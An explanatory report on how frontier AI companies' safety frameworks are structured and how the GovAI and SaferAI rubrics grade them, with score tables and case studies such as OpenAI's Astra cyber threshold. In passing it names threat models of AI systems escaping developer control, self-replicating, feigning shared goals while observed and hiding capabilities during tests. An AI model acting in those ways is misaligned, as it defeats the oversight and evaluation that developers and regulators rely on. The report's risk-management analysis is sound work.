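# How Frontier AI Safety Frameworks Scored Against Published Rubrics, 2023 to 2026

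## Safety frameworks and the companies that publish them

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company explains how it will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable models. These risks include help with building a biological weapon, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape their developers' control. Companies give these documents different names, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, but they serve roughly the same purpose. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies, including Anthropic, had published one.

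Since 2023, researchers have also proposed criteria for judging these documents, and a few groups have graded them against such criteria. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk management organization SaferAI, provides the fullest grading, with scores for all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, which builds language models for businesses, scored lowest, at 8%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scores this low may be natural in such a young field.

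### What goes into a framework

Stelling and colleagues divide a framework into four parts, following a scheme Campos and colleagues proposed in 2025. The scheme combines established practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking with what AI companies have started to do on their own.

A company first identifies risks by listing the dangers it knows about, describing how it will look for others, and working out the steps by which a model's abilities could lead to harm. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), an inventory by the nonprofit that introduced the idea of such policies, lists three dangers as the most common: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. Some companies add models that can copy themselves across servers and earn money to keep running, or models that pretend to share their developers'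 goals while being observed. The lists differ between companies. Google DeepMind's includes harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend), Meta's covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, and Cohere's is mostly about everyday harms such as malware, discriminatory outputs and insecure code.

A company's risk assessment should begin with a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity. Nobody can measure that probability directly from a model, so the company needs proxies that it can measure. One is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. Another is a safeguard threshold, which sets how well the protections must work once the model has crossed the capability threshold. (Stelling and colleagues call these key risk indicator (KRI) and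 key control indicator (KCI) thresholds, respectively.) Together they form an if-then rule. The framework should also explain why following this rule keeps the company within its risk tolerance, and it should leave a safety margin in case abilities arrive sooner than expected. If the company cannot meet the safeguard threshold, it should stop developing or deploying the model until it can.

Three kinds of protection limit risks. Containment measures are security controls that keep a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from being stolen or leaked. Deployment measures guard against misuse of a released model, for instance by filtering requests and answers or monitoring usage. Assurance processes provide evidence that a capable model will not itself act harmfully. One form of assurance is a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. The argument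 might be that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that the controls around it would hold even if it had that ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm.

The last part, governance, covers who makes the decisions, who checks them, and what outsiders can see. It matters because the person deciding whether a model is safe enough to release often works for a company that badly wants to release it.

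Aviation became safe largely by investigating crashes. Stelling and colleagues doubt that AI companies can count on learning the same way, which is a reason to write safety frameworks before the danger exists. Some of the possible harms are irreversible, and AI abilities may improve faster than safeguards do. Unlike an aircraft engine, a capable model might also hide what it can do during a test.

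### A threshold in practice

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical", whose wording METR reproduces. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before deploying it. A model reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans to release the model.

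On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have reached Critical in cybersecurity. The company already required monitoring whenever its stronger models used tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. It also required its strictest security for work involving Astra, and a significant number of jobs stayed on hold until engineers could move them to computing environments that met the new standard. On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the model Critical, a first for an OpenAI model. It reported that, with suitable tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown vulnerabilities and work out how to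 exploit them, even in well-defended systems and without step-by-step human direction.

This is close to how the if-then rule should work. OpenAI suspected that a model had crossed a threshold and tightened its protections on preliminary evidence, before it had settled the question. A separate incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, also alarmed OpenAI in the same weeks, and OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in response to both. It worked out many of the new security requirements during this period and concluded that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. A reader of the 2025 document could therefore have predicted that the Critical threshold would bring safeguards during development, but probably not most of the specific safeguards OpenAI chose.

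### From one policy to twelve

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published its first version on September 19 of that year. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anthropic defined levels of capability and attached to each a set of required protections, which it called AI Safety Levels. It promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. OpenAI (2023) followed on December 18 with a "beta" Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

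Later that month, governments and companies met in Seoul for the second in a series of international AI summits. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, promising to publish a safety framework. Four more signed afterwards, so twenty companies had agreed to do what only three had done before. The promise was voluntary, and there was no penalty for breaking it.

By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published safety frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. All twelve had signed the Seoul commitments, either at the summit or later. The eight signatories not on the list were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. The list included no Chinese developers.

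METR also recorded which elements each of the twelve documents contained, but did not score them. All twelve addressed deployment measures, accountability and how the company would update the document, and eleven addressed the security of model weights. Fewer included the elements that would burden a company most. Nine had capability thresholds (Naver, Cohere and Nvidia did not), eight gave conditions for halting development, and seven stated an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, so that the results would not understate the danger.

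An inventory like this is designed to count a passage whether its wording is firm or loose. METR, for example, credits xAI with capability thresholds, quoting a passage about thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize". Determining whether that amounts to a commitment requires a more detailed assessment than a checklist.

### The versions in force

Companies revise their frameworks often, so a grade applies only to the version scored and can go out of date within months. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The table gives the latest known version for seven of the larger developers. The last five rows use the documents METR listed in December 2025.

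| Company | Framework | Version | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4 | In effect from July 8, 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2 | Updated April 15, 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.0 | Listed December 2025 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | No number given | Listed December 2025 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | No number given | Listed December 2025 |
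| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | No number given | Listed December 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | No number given | Listed December 2025 |

SaferAI gave Anthropic 34% for version 2.2 of its safety policy. That version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), opens with a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic replaced it with a comprehensive rewrite in February 2026, so the score describes a policy that is no longer in force. OpenAI's entry may also become outdated, because the company announced in August 2026 that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover the safeguards it had added for Astra.

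### What the law now requires

For the first two years, a company with a weak framework risked little more than embarrassment. Two sets of rules have changed that. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to write a framework, publish it on their websites, implement it and comply with it. Among other things, the framework must explain how the company defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, and it must cover models that the company uses only internally. In the European Union, the AI Act places obligations on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Providers can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice, which requires them to give a framework to the EU's AI Office. The Code is stricter about thresholds than SB 53, because signatories must define measurable tiers of risk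 based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

California requires companies to publish their frameworks on a public website, while European rules, as Stelling and colleagues describe them, require companies to supply them to a regulator. A company missing from METR's list might therefore have a framework that it has shared only with a regulator.

Both regimes leave much of the drafting to the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Because companies hold much of the technical expertise, they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies then check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The weakness of this approach is that if the law fines companies for breaking their own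 commitments, a company can limit its obligations by committing to little. A grade gives regulators a rough measure of how much they can enforce. It can also help them answer the complaint that a stricter commitment would be impractical, since a detailed comparison will often show that a competitor has already made it.

The best-known frameworks may not be the ones the law applies to. On May 28, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework (distinct from Microsoft's document of the same name) to explain how its practices line up with SB 53 and the EU Code. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its approach, including internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic likewise describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and handles SB 53's definitions of catastrophic risk in "separate compliance frameworks". Graders should probably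 keep reading the voluntary documents to learn what a company intends to do, but they will also have to read the compliance documents to learn what a regulator could hold it to. SaferAI's 2025 scores predate OpenAI's compliance document.

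## How the rubrics turn a document into a grade

GovAI and SaferAI have each published a detailed rubric for grading safety frameworks. GovAI's has seven broad criteria. An expert reads a framework and gives it a letter from A to F on each one, with no arithmetic. SaferAI's has 65 narrow criteria, each with a checklist, a percentage scale and a fixed weight, so the total is calculated from the graders' marks. Both methods rely on human judgment, because SaferAI's graders still have to mark each criterion, and someone else had to decide how much each one counts.

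### The GovAI rubric

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) set out the GovAI rubric in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*. It has three categories. Effectiveness is whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, adherence is whether the company will follow it, and assurance is whether outsiders can check either of those things. The authors divide these categories into seven criteria and add 21 indicators, which give a grader more concrete things to look for before choosing a letter grade.

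| Category | Criterion | What the grader judges | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | How likely the framework is to keep risks acceptable, if the company follows it | Causal pathways, empirical evidence, expert opinion |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | Whether the framework allows for uncertainty | Safety margins, redundancies, stress testing, revisions |
| Adherence | Feasibility | How hard the commitments are to meet | Difficulty, competence, resources |
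| Adherence | Compliance | How likely the company is to keep its commitments | Ownership, incentives, monitoring, oversight |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Whether the staff who implement the framework have the means to do so | Access to resources, autonomy |
| Assurance | Transparency | Whether outsiders can understand the commitments and the reasons for them | Clarity, comprehensiveness, rationales |
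| Assurance | External scrutiny | Whether third parties examine the framework | Expert review, implementation audits |

Credibility is probably the hardest of these to grade. The grader looks for a causal pathway, a chain of reasoning from the company's threat models, tests and safeguards to the conclusion that risk stays acceptable. The grader then looks for evidence for this reasoning. Experiments and relevant case studies count for more than agreement among experts, who may be biased. Alaga and colleagues keep credibility separate from industry practice. They point out that the ideal framework might forbid training any frontier model until someone could formally verify that it was safe, in which case a company could adopt every practice the industry recommends and still deserve a poor grade.

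Robustness covers what happens if that reasoning is wrong. A company might add safeguards before a model reaches the capability threshold, or use several overlapping methods so that no single failure is disastrous. These precautions have downsides, and graders should consider whether the extra safety justifies them.

A company that promises almost nothing can easily keep its promises, so it could do well on feasibility while failing on credibility. Alaga and colleagues have the opposite case in mind, in which a company relies on a commitment to control a serious risk and then discovers that nobody can carry it out. Compliance concerns whether staff will follow the policy even when they find it a chore. Empowerment concerns whether they have the time, money and information to do so, and whether the product team can obstruct them.

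Grades run from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). Each grade reflects how far the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement remains, and whether the company's effort matches the stakes. An A means any further improvement would be marginal, and a B means only minor improvements remain. A C means the framework satisfies the core of the criterion but has notable gaps, and the company's effort is slightly less than the stakes require. A D means the framework only partially satisfies the criterion and has major gaps. An E means its weaknesses cast doubt on its overall quality, and an F means almost every part needs work.

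Alaga and colleagues admit that graders may struggle to tell the middle grades apart. The definitions do not help much, since the line between "notable" and "major" room for improvement is a matter of opinion. The scale also has no clear grade for a company that tried very hard and still produced a weak framework.

The paper opens with a grid of invented letter grades for five frameworks. Alaga and colleagues included it to show what a completed grading would look like, and they named the columns Framework 1 to Framework 5. By their count, only four companies had published a safety framework at the time, so the five could not all have been real. The Ds and Es in the grid are therefore not evidence about Anthropic, OpenAI or any other company.

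The GovAI rubric may never have been used to grade a real safety framework. Stelling and colleagues, who were still revising their study in 2026, describe it as a proposal that its authors did not apply, and they name no later grading that used it.

### What a grader can learn without inside access

Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to apply their rubric. The least resource-intensive is a survey, in which independent experts from government, academia or civil society grade each criterion and explain their reasons, and the organizers average the grades. Alaga and colleagues would like more than 20 respondents, but the field is small and the form takes a while to fill in.

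A Delphi study starts with the same survey, then shows the participants their combined grades and an anonymous summary of their reasons. The participants discuss these in a workshop and can change their grades afterward. Good arguments can spread this way, but so can the opinions of prominent people, and the scheduling is a lot of work.

Auditors can see much more, because the company gives them confidential information, usually under a non-disclosure agreement, and lets them interview staff, examine financial documents and watch safety tests. Audits are slow, can be expensive and require the company's cooperation. Alaga and colleagues expect them to help most with credibility, feasibility, compliance and empowerment, so these criteria are probably hard to judge from the published document alone.

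Transparency is the easiest criterion to grade from the text, because it is a property of the text. Ideally, an outsider could implement the framework from the description alone. External scrutiny is nearly as easy to grade, since it depends on whether the company explicitly commits to regular outside review. A reader can also judge most of robustness by looking for safety margins, backup methods and a plan for revisions. Deciding whether a margin is wide enough takes expertise, but not always inside access.

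A reader can only partly assess credibility, by checking whether the company gives a causal pathway and whether the steps make sense. The company may never share some of the other evidence, such as how the safeguards performed in tests.

Graders cannot determine feasibility from a document alone. For example, someone grading OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework could hardly have known how much of the company's computing would fall short of the security it later required for Astra. Likely compliance is just as hard to judge. A company can write down who is responsible for what and how staff may report violations, but a grader will not learn from this whether managers earn bonuses for shipping on time or what happened to the last person who asked for a delay. Empowerment is hard to judge too, because any company can write that its safety team is independent.

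Alaga and colleagues recommend grading only the seven criteria. Grading all 21 indicators would often take too long, and a single overall grade would hide too much. They give the example of a framework that gets an F for both credibility and robustness and an A for the other five criteria. Nobody should praise such a framework, yet its average would be 3.6, between a B and a C, if an A is worth 5 and an F is worth 0.

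For anyone who wants a total anyway, "A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" suggests giving each of the three categories a weight and multiplying the results, so that a very low score in one category drags down the total. Multiplying has that effect, but the weights don't change the ranking, because doubling the weight on effectiveness doubles every framework's total. To make effectiveness count for more, a grader would have to raise the effectiveness score to a power.

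### Titus's nine criteria

The earlier *Scaling AI Safely* (Federation of American Scientists, 2024), by J. Titus, lists nine criteria adapted from METR's original proposal and from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own documents. Among other things, a company should cover the whole range of catastrophic risks, including ones nobody has identified yet, and say how much risk it will accept in terms of likelihood and severity. It should quantify its thresholds where it can, describe its tests in detail, and commit in advance to safeguards for each threshold. Those safeguards also have to work, which Titus considers perhaps the most important and difficult thing to evaluate.

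Titus compared the first versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks with these criteria in words but gave no scores. Stelling and colleagues describe the criteria as proposed but not applied, which is true of the scoring but undersells the work. Neither company had declared how much risk it would accept. Anthropic's next risk level began where a model would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophic misuse, and reasonable people could disagree about when that had happened. Titus concluded that both documents did more good than harm but were too vague and not cautious enough.

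Titus also raised a problem that is hard to capture in any company's grade. Some of the danger may come from the combined effect of many developers' systems, as with climate change, and a promise by one company does little about that.

### From risk management to 65 criteria

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) devised the four-part scheme behind SaferAI's criteria: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. They observe that AI companies' safety policies generally did not build on the risk management literature, or even cite it.

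The central idea of Campos and colleagues is that any two of the risk tolerance, the capability threshold and the safeguard threshold determine the third. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a company will accept a 1% chance per year of a certain disaster, and that releasing a model at the capability threshold without safeguards would create a 10% chance. The safeguards must then cut the risk by at least nine-tenths. If the company can only build safeguards that halve the risk, it has to accept a 5% chance or lower the capability threshold to where the risk without safeguards is 2%. Campos and colleagues think companies are usually limited by their safeguards in roughly this way. Few safeguards exist for the worst risks, so the main thing a company can adjust is how capable its models become.

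To estimate such numbers, a company needs a risk model, a step-by-step account of how an AI's abilities could lead to harm. Nuclear engineers build theirs from event trees, which follow the consequences of an initial failure, and fault trees, which work backward from a failure to its possible causes. For AI, Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts to estimate the steps. For example, a panel might decide which cybersecurity task an AI would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points.

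Stelling and colleagues turned this scheme into 65 criteria. Campos and colleagues present event trees and fault trees as a model for AI companies, so one criterion covers whether a company commits to a precise method of this sort. They also want companies not to suppress outside evaluators' findings, and another criterion covers whether a company commits to letting evaluators write their reports independently.

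Campos and colleagues describe how a company should manage risk, while Stelling and colleagues grade what it has promised in one document. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, also drew on research papers and model cards (the reports companies publish about particular models). Stelling and colleagues leave these out, partly because they may describe practices a company has since dropped, and partly because some companies publish far more of them than others.

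### Marks, wording and weights

Graders choose from seven marks: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100. A framework gets 0 if it does not mention the matter and 10 if it barely acknowledges it. A partial treatment with sparse detail gets 25, and a structured approach with important gaps gets 50. Substantial detail with minor gaps gets 75, a comprehensive and mature treatment gets 90, and one that meets the highest possible standard gets 100. Stelling and colleagues made the steps smaller at the ends because they think precision matters more there, for instance in telling a passing mention from silence. A borderline call therefore changes the mark by 25 points near the middle of the scale, but by only 10 at the bottom.

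A commitment worded "we will" also scores higher than one worded "we may consider", because one purpose of a safety framework is to settle what a company will do about a danger before it arises, while staff, regulators and the public can still examine the plan. Stelling and colleagues set no fixed deduction for a "may", so each grader has to decide how much it should lower the score.

On some criteria, a company can make up for vague promises by letting third parties verify what it does. For containment and deployment measures, for example, the company gets the higher of two marks, one for its own account and one for outside verification. None of the twelve companies scored well enough on outside verification for this rule to change its result.

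The four parts count for 25% each, but identification has nine criteria, analysis and evaluation 15, treatment 21 and governance 20. An average criterion in risk identification therefore counts for more than twice as much as one in governance. Stelling and colleagues weighted the criteria within each part by how important they thought each one was. A criterion's share of the total is its weight within its part multiplied by 25%. The two heaviest criteria, at 5% each, are how well a company covers the known risks and how well it justifies leaving any out. A policy of halting development when safeguards fall short is worth 3.25%, and a promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings is worth about 0.2%. Other experts could defend different weights, and many would probably rank the halting policy above the explanation of omitted risks.

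One researcher gave the initial marks for identification, analysis and treatment, and another gave those for governance. Two more then reviewed all the marks to check that the reasoning was sound and that the team had treated companies consistently. They kept revising until few disagreements remained. Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria make 780 marks, and the team wrote more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggested improvements, so anyone who disputes a score can find the passage and the judgment behind it. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, so readers may want to check that company's marks more closely.

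Stelling and colleagues think broad criteria like robustness identify important properties but don't specify what a company should do about them. They expect a framework that scores highly on their 65 criteria to do well on broader rubrics too. This seems right for transparency and external scrutiny but doubtful for feasibility, because hardly any of the 65 criteria concern whether a company can do what it promises. A company could raise its SaferAI score by committing to safeguards that nobody knows how to build, and a GovAI grader would be right to mark it down for that.

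### Amazon's score from bottom to top

The calculation starts with containment, Amazon's strongest area. The graders gave Amazon 90 for how precisely it defines its containment measures. An appendix lists them over nearly three pages, including the encryption standard for model data and the hardware tokens engineers need for access. The criterion calls for measures tied to each safeguard threshold, but Amazon does not explain how security would differ for a more dangerous model. The graders assumed that the whole list applies to every current model and to any model past a capability threshold, which is a fairly generous reading.

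Amazon got 50 for proof that its measures are sufficient. It uses formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that software behaves as specified, on critical components such as encryption and authorization. The proofs run again automatically whenever an engineer changes this code, and a change that fails is rejected. These proofs are impressive, but they do not show that the measures as a whole would keep out the attackers Amazon has in mind. The checklist allows no more than 50 unless a company shows this in advance.

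Precision counts for 60% of the containment score and proof for 40%, which gives 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74. The rest of the calculation works the same way, one level at a time.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Containment measures | 60% of 90 + 40% of 50 | 74 |
| Deployment measures | 60% of 25 + 40% of 25 | 25 |
| Assurance processes | Marks of 25, 0 and 10 | 10 (as printed) |
| Mitigation | 35% of 74 + 35% of 25 + 30% of 10 | 38 |
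| Monitoring | 40% of 13 + 40% of 0 + 10% of 21 + 10% of 5 | 8 |
| Risk treatment | Average of 38 and 8 | 23 |
| Total | Average of 11 (identification), 16 (analysis and evaluation), 23 (treatment) and 21 (governance) | 18 |

The low marks mostly reflect missing detail. Amazon lists several deployment measures, including training that makes a model resist malicious fine-tuning and filters on requests and answers, but it does not match them to specific thresholds. It promises to test whether its safeguards are adequate but does not explain how it will test them or what result would count as adequate. Under monitoring, it commits to evaluating models "on an ongoing basis" but scores 0 for frequency because it names no interval.

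Amazon's assurance score does not match the published weights. Its three marks are 25 for plans to develop assurance processes, 0 for evidence that they would be enough, and 10 for stating the assumptions behind them. Weighted at the stated 40%, 40% and 20%, these come to 12, but the published score is 10. Other companies' assurance scores show similar gaps. A first weight of about 33%, with the other two unchanged, reproduces all twelve published scores, although the weights then add up to only 93%. This looks like a spreadsheet error. Amazon's mitigation score rounds to 38 either way.

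Containment accounts for about 3.2 of Amazon's 18 points, nearly a fifth, though it carries less than 5% of the weight. But any single mark has little effect on the total. If the graders had read the appendix less generously and given 50 instead of 90 for precision, the containment score would have dropped from 74 to 50, but the total by only about one point, to 17. Consistently stricter grading across all 65 criteria would lower the total far more.

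## Overall scores and the criteria most frameworks met

Stelling and colleagues found a median total score of 18% across the twelve frameworks, which was also Amazon's score. Eight companies scored 20% or less, and no company reached 50% in any of the four parts.

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
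| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
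| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

These scores describe the frameworks as they stood in 2025. The graders used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic dates to May 14, 2025, version 2 of OpenAI's framework, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's and the August 2025 version of xAI's. The Google DeepMind and xAI versions came out during the grading, so the graders rescored the criteria they affected. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, a broader grading of AI companies' safety practices, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. It also found that these frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits or clear decision authority. At least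 five rows of the table are therefore probably out of date, though not necessarily by much.

Small differences between the totals mean little. Anthropic beat OpenAI by one point. The criterion for justifying excluded risks carries 5% of the weight, so OpenAI would have come first if the graders had given it 75 instead of 50 on that criterion. Six companies, from Meta down to Nvidia, are within five points of one another. The nine-point gap between OpenAI and G42 is more reliable, because changing any single mark could not close it.

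Companies with similar totals can also have very different frameworks. xAI and Nvidia both scored 16%, but xAI did fairly well at identifying and analyzing risks and got only 5% for treating them, while Nvidia did best on governance. Google DeepMind scored 22% for identifying risks and 12% for governance, while Microsoft scored 7% and 25%.

### The peer ceiling

A framework that combined the strongest commitments companies had already written down for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median and well above the best actual score of 34%. Stelling and colleagues calculated this figure, which they call a peer ceiling, to check whether unrealistic criteria might explain the low scores. They took the highest of the twelve marks on each of the 65 criteria, such as Amazon's 90 for defining its containment measures, and combined them using the usual weights.

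The ceiling calculated from the published marks is slightly higher than the printed one, at about 57% for risk treatment and 55% overall. The printed figures seem to leave out the marks for spotting new risks after a model's release, but the difference is too small to affect the argument.

The gap between the ceiling and the median is widest in governance, at 75% against 20%, and narrowest in risk analysis and evaluation, at 39% against 17%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that these gaps have different causes. AI companies can copy the board risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors that banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long used, so the researchers call the governance gap an adoption problem. Risk analysis, where even the best frameworks do poorly, may have an innovation problem instead, because nobody has a mature method for deciding how much risk from a frontier model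 is acceptable or for showing that safeguards keep the risk below that level.

This reading is plausible, but the ceiling is weaker evidence for it than it appears. Any company could copy the twelve best passages on each subject into one document yet be unable to do everything the document describes. Amazon can describe its encryption hardware at length because it runs a very large cloud business, and a startup like Magic would struggle to match that hardware. Governance measures are easier to combine. G42's management risk committee, OpenAI's advisory group and Microsoft's internal audit do different jobs, and a large bank would normally have all three.

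Taking the highest of twelve marks also favors marks that were too generous. For example, Amazon's 90 for containment relied on a charitable reading of its appendix, and the ceiling includes it in full.

### Leads from outside the frontier

Some of the best marks may have gone to companies with little at stake. Stelling and colleagues classed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as frontier developers, and found that a company outside this group had the highest mark on 16 of the 65 criteria. They suggest that the frontier developers may have something to learn from the others, or that companies with less capable models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because nobody presses them to deliver.

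Four of the 16 leads mean little because the highest mark was only 10 on three of the criteria and 25 on the fourth. The other twelve are more substantial. Amazon led on two containment criteria, and G42, Microsoft and Nvidia led on three each, mostly in governance. Nvidia, for instance, got the highest mark for incident procedures because it commits to regular safety drills.

Cohere came last overall but had the clearest method for deciding which risks to prioritize. "We then assess the likelihood and severity of potential harms," it writes, and it rates examples from low to very high. It scored 75 on this criterion, while no frontier developer scored more than 25. But Cohere applies the method to everyday harms, which companies can already observe. The likelihood of an AI-assisted pandemic is much harder to rate, so a frontier developer could copy the format without learning much more about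 how likely one is.

Recalculating the ceiling from the published marks of only the five frontier developers lowers it from 55% to about 48% overall, and from 75% to about 61% in governance. The other seven companies therefore account for some of the governance gap but not most of it, because 61% is still three times the median. Overpromising doesn't seem common among them either, since six of the seven have totals at or below the median. The exception is G42, whose framework SaferAI helped write. Leaving out G42 alone would lower the governance ceiling to about 70%.

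So the adoption half of the reading survives reasonably well, with one qualification. Some companies may already have the governance and simply not have written it into their frameworks. US stock exchanges require listed companies to have a board audit committee, and the criterion on board oversight accepts an audit committee. Amazon, Meta and Nvidia still scored 0 on it, because their frameworks describe no such role for the board. (An ordinary audit committee may of course never look at AI risk.)

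The claim about innovation is weaker, because the ceiling could be low even if companies know how to do better. Two of the risk analysis criteria concern how a company sets its risk tolerance. Companies earn marks on one for consulting the public or regulators, and the best mark was 10. They earn marks on the other for explaining any departure from the norms of other industries, and all twelve scored 0. A company could do both with existing methods, and full marks on these two criteria would raise the ceiling for risk analysis from 39% to about 46%.

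The rubric probably also accounts for some of the difference. A company can score well on many governance criteria by describing a role or committee and its duties, but for risk analysis it has to show that its thresholds would keep risk acceptable, which is much harder to do in a policy document.

### What most frameworks did well

More than half of the companies scored 50 or higher on only four of the 65 criteria. Even a score of 50 means the graders saw important gaps. The table lists the four criteria, followed by two on testing that about half of the companies met.

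| Criterion | Companies scoring 50 or more | Highest mark | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols for go/no-go decisions | 10 | 75 (six companies) | 1.6% |
| Telling the public about risks | 9 | 75 (four companies) | 0.4% |
| Security thresholds, described in words | 7 | 90 (G42) | 0.9% |
| Describing the governance structure | 7 | 90 (Microsoft) | 0.4% |
| Drawing out a model's full abilities in tests | 6 | 90 (OpenAI) | 1.5% |
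| Frequency of testing | 5 | 100 (Anthropic) | 1.3% |

The four most widely met criteria together make up only about 3% of the total weight, which helps explain how companies could do fairly well on them and still score so low overall.

### Deciding whether to go ahead

A go/no-go protocol sets out who decides whether to develop or release a model, and on what basis. Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI each scored 75 for theirs.

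At Amazon, the team that tests a model reports any result above a capability threshold to the senior vice president responsible for the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders then review the safeguard plan, and later the tests of those safeguards, before deciding whether to release the model. Amazon's default is that "Models may not be publicly released unless safeguards are applied." The graders gave Amazon 75 because a reader can tell who makes the decision and what evidence they will have.

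Microsoft requires a written case that safeguards have brought the model down to low or medium risk, that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that customers can use it securely. Executive officers or their delegates then decide whether to release the model. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group can recommend deployment, ask for more tests or find the safeguards inadequate, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. The graders wanted OpenAI to be clearer about when it makes these decisions and whether it revisits them.

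xAI and Cohere each got 10 because their protocols were vague. For most of the others this was probably one of the easier criteria, since a company that releases software already has some kind of launch process and loses little by describing it. A protocol also leaves the decision-makers free to decide as they like. On the criterion for a policy of halting development when safeguards fall short, nobody scored above 50.

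### Telling the public about risks

Nine companies scored 50 or more for telling the public which risks their models pose. Amazon, G42, Magic and Meta each scored 50 for listing the risks and promising some documentation for each model. Few companies would be expected to fail this criterion, since a framework is itself a public document about risks.

Most of the companies that scored 75 specified what they would publish. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results for each area it tracks and "our reasoning for the deployment decision". Outsiders can then learn what the model can do and check the deployment decision against the framework. Microsoft says that "the model's risk classification will be shared publicly", although it may withhold details that are dangerous or commercially sensitive. Anthropic promises summaries of its reports on capabilities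 and safeguards, and periodic information about possible breaches of its policy. xAI also scored 75, largely for describing its risks clearly.

Google DeepMind scored only 25. Its framework covers more kinds of risk than most competitors' frameworks, but does not commit the company to publishing risk assessments of its models.

### Testing what a model can do

A capability threshold is only useful if the company's tests would detect a model crossing it. Models often refuse dangerous requests during ordinary testing, but an attacker who has stolen the weights can train those refusals away. To learn how dangerous a model really is, a company therefore has to work about as hard as the attacker would. METR counted seven frameworks that stated an intention to draw out a model's full abilities. SaferAI's graders also gave seven frameworks scores above 0 for this, but the scores ranged from 25 to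 90.

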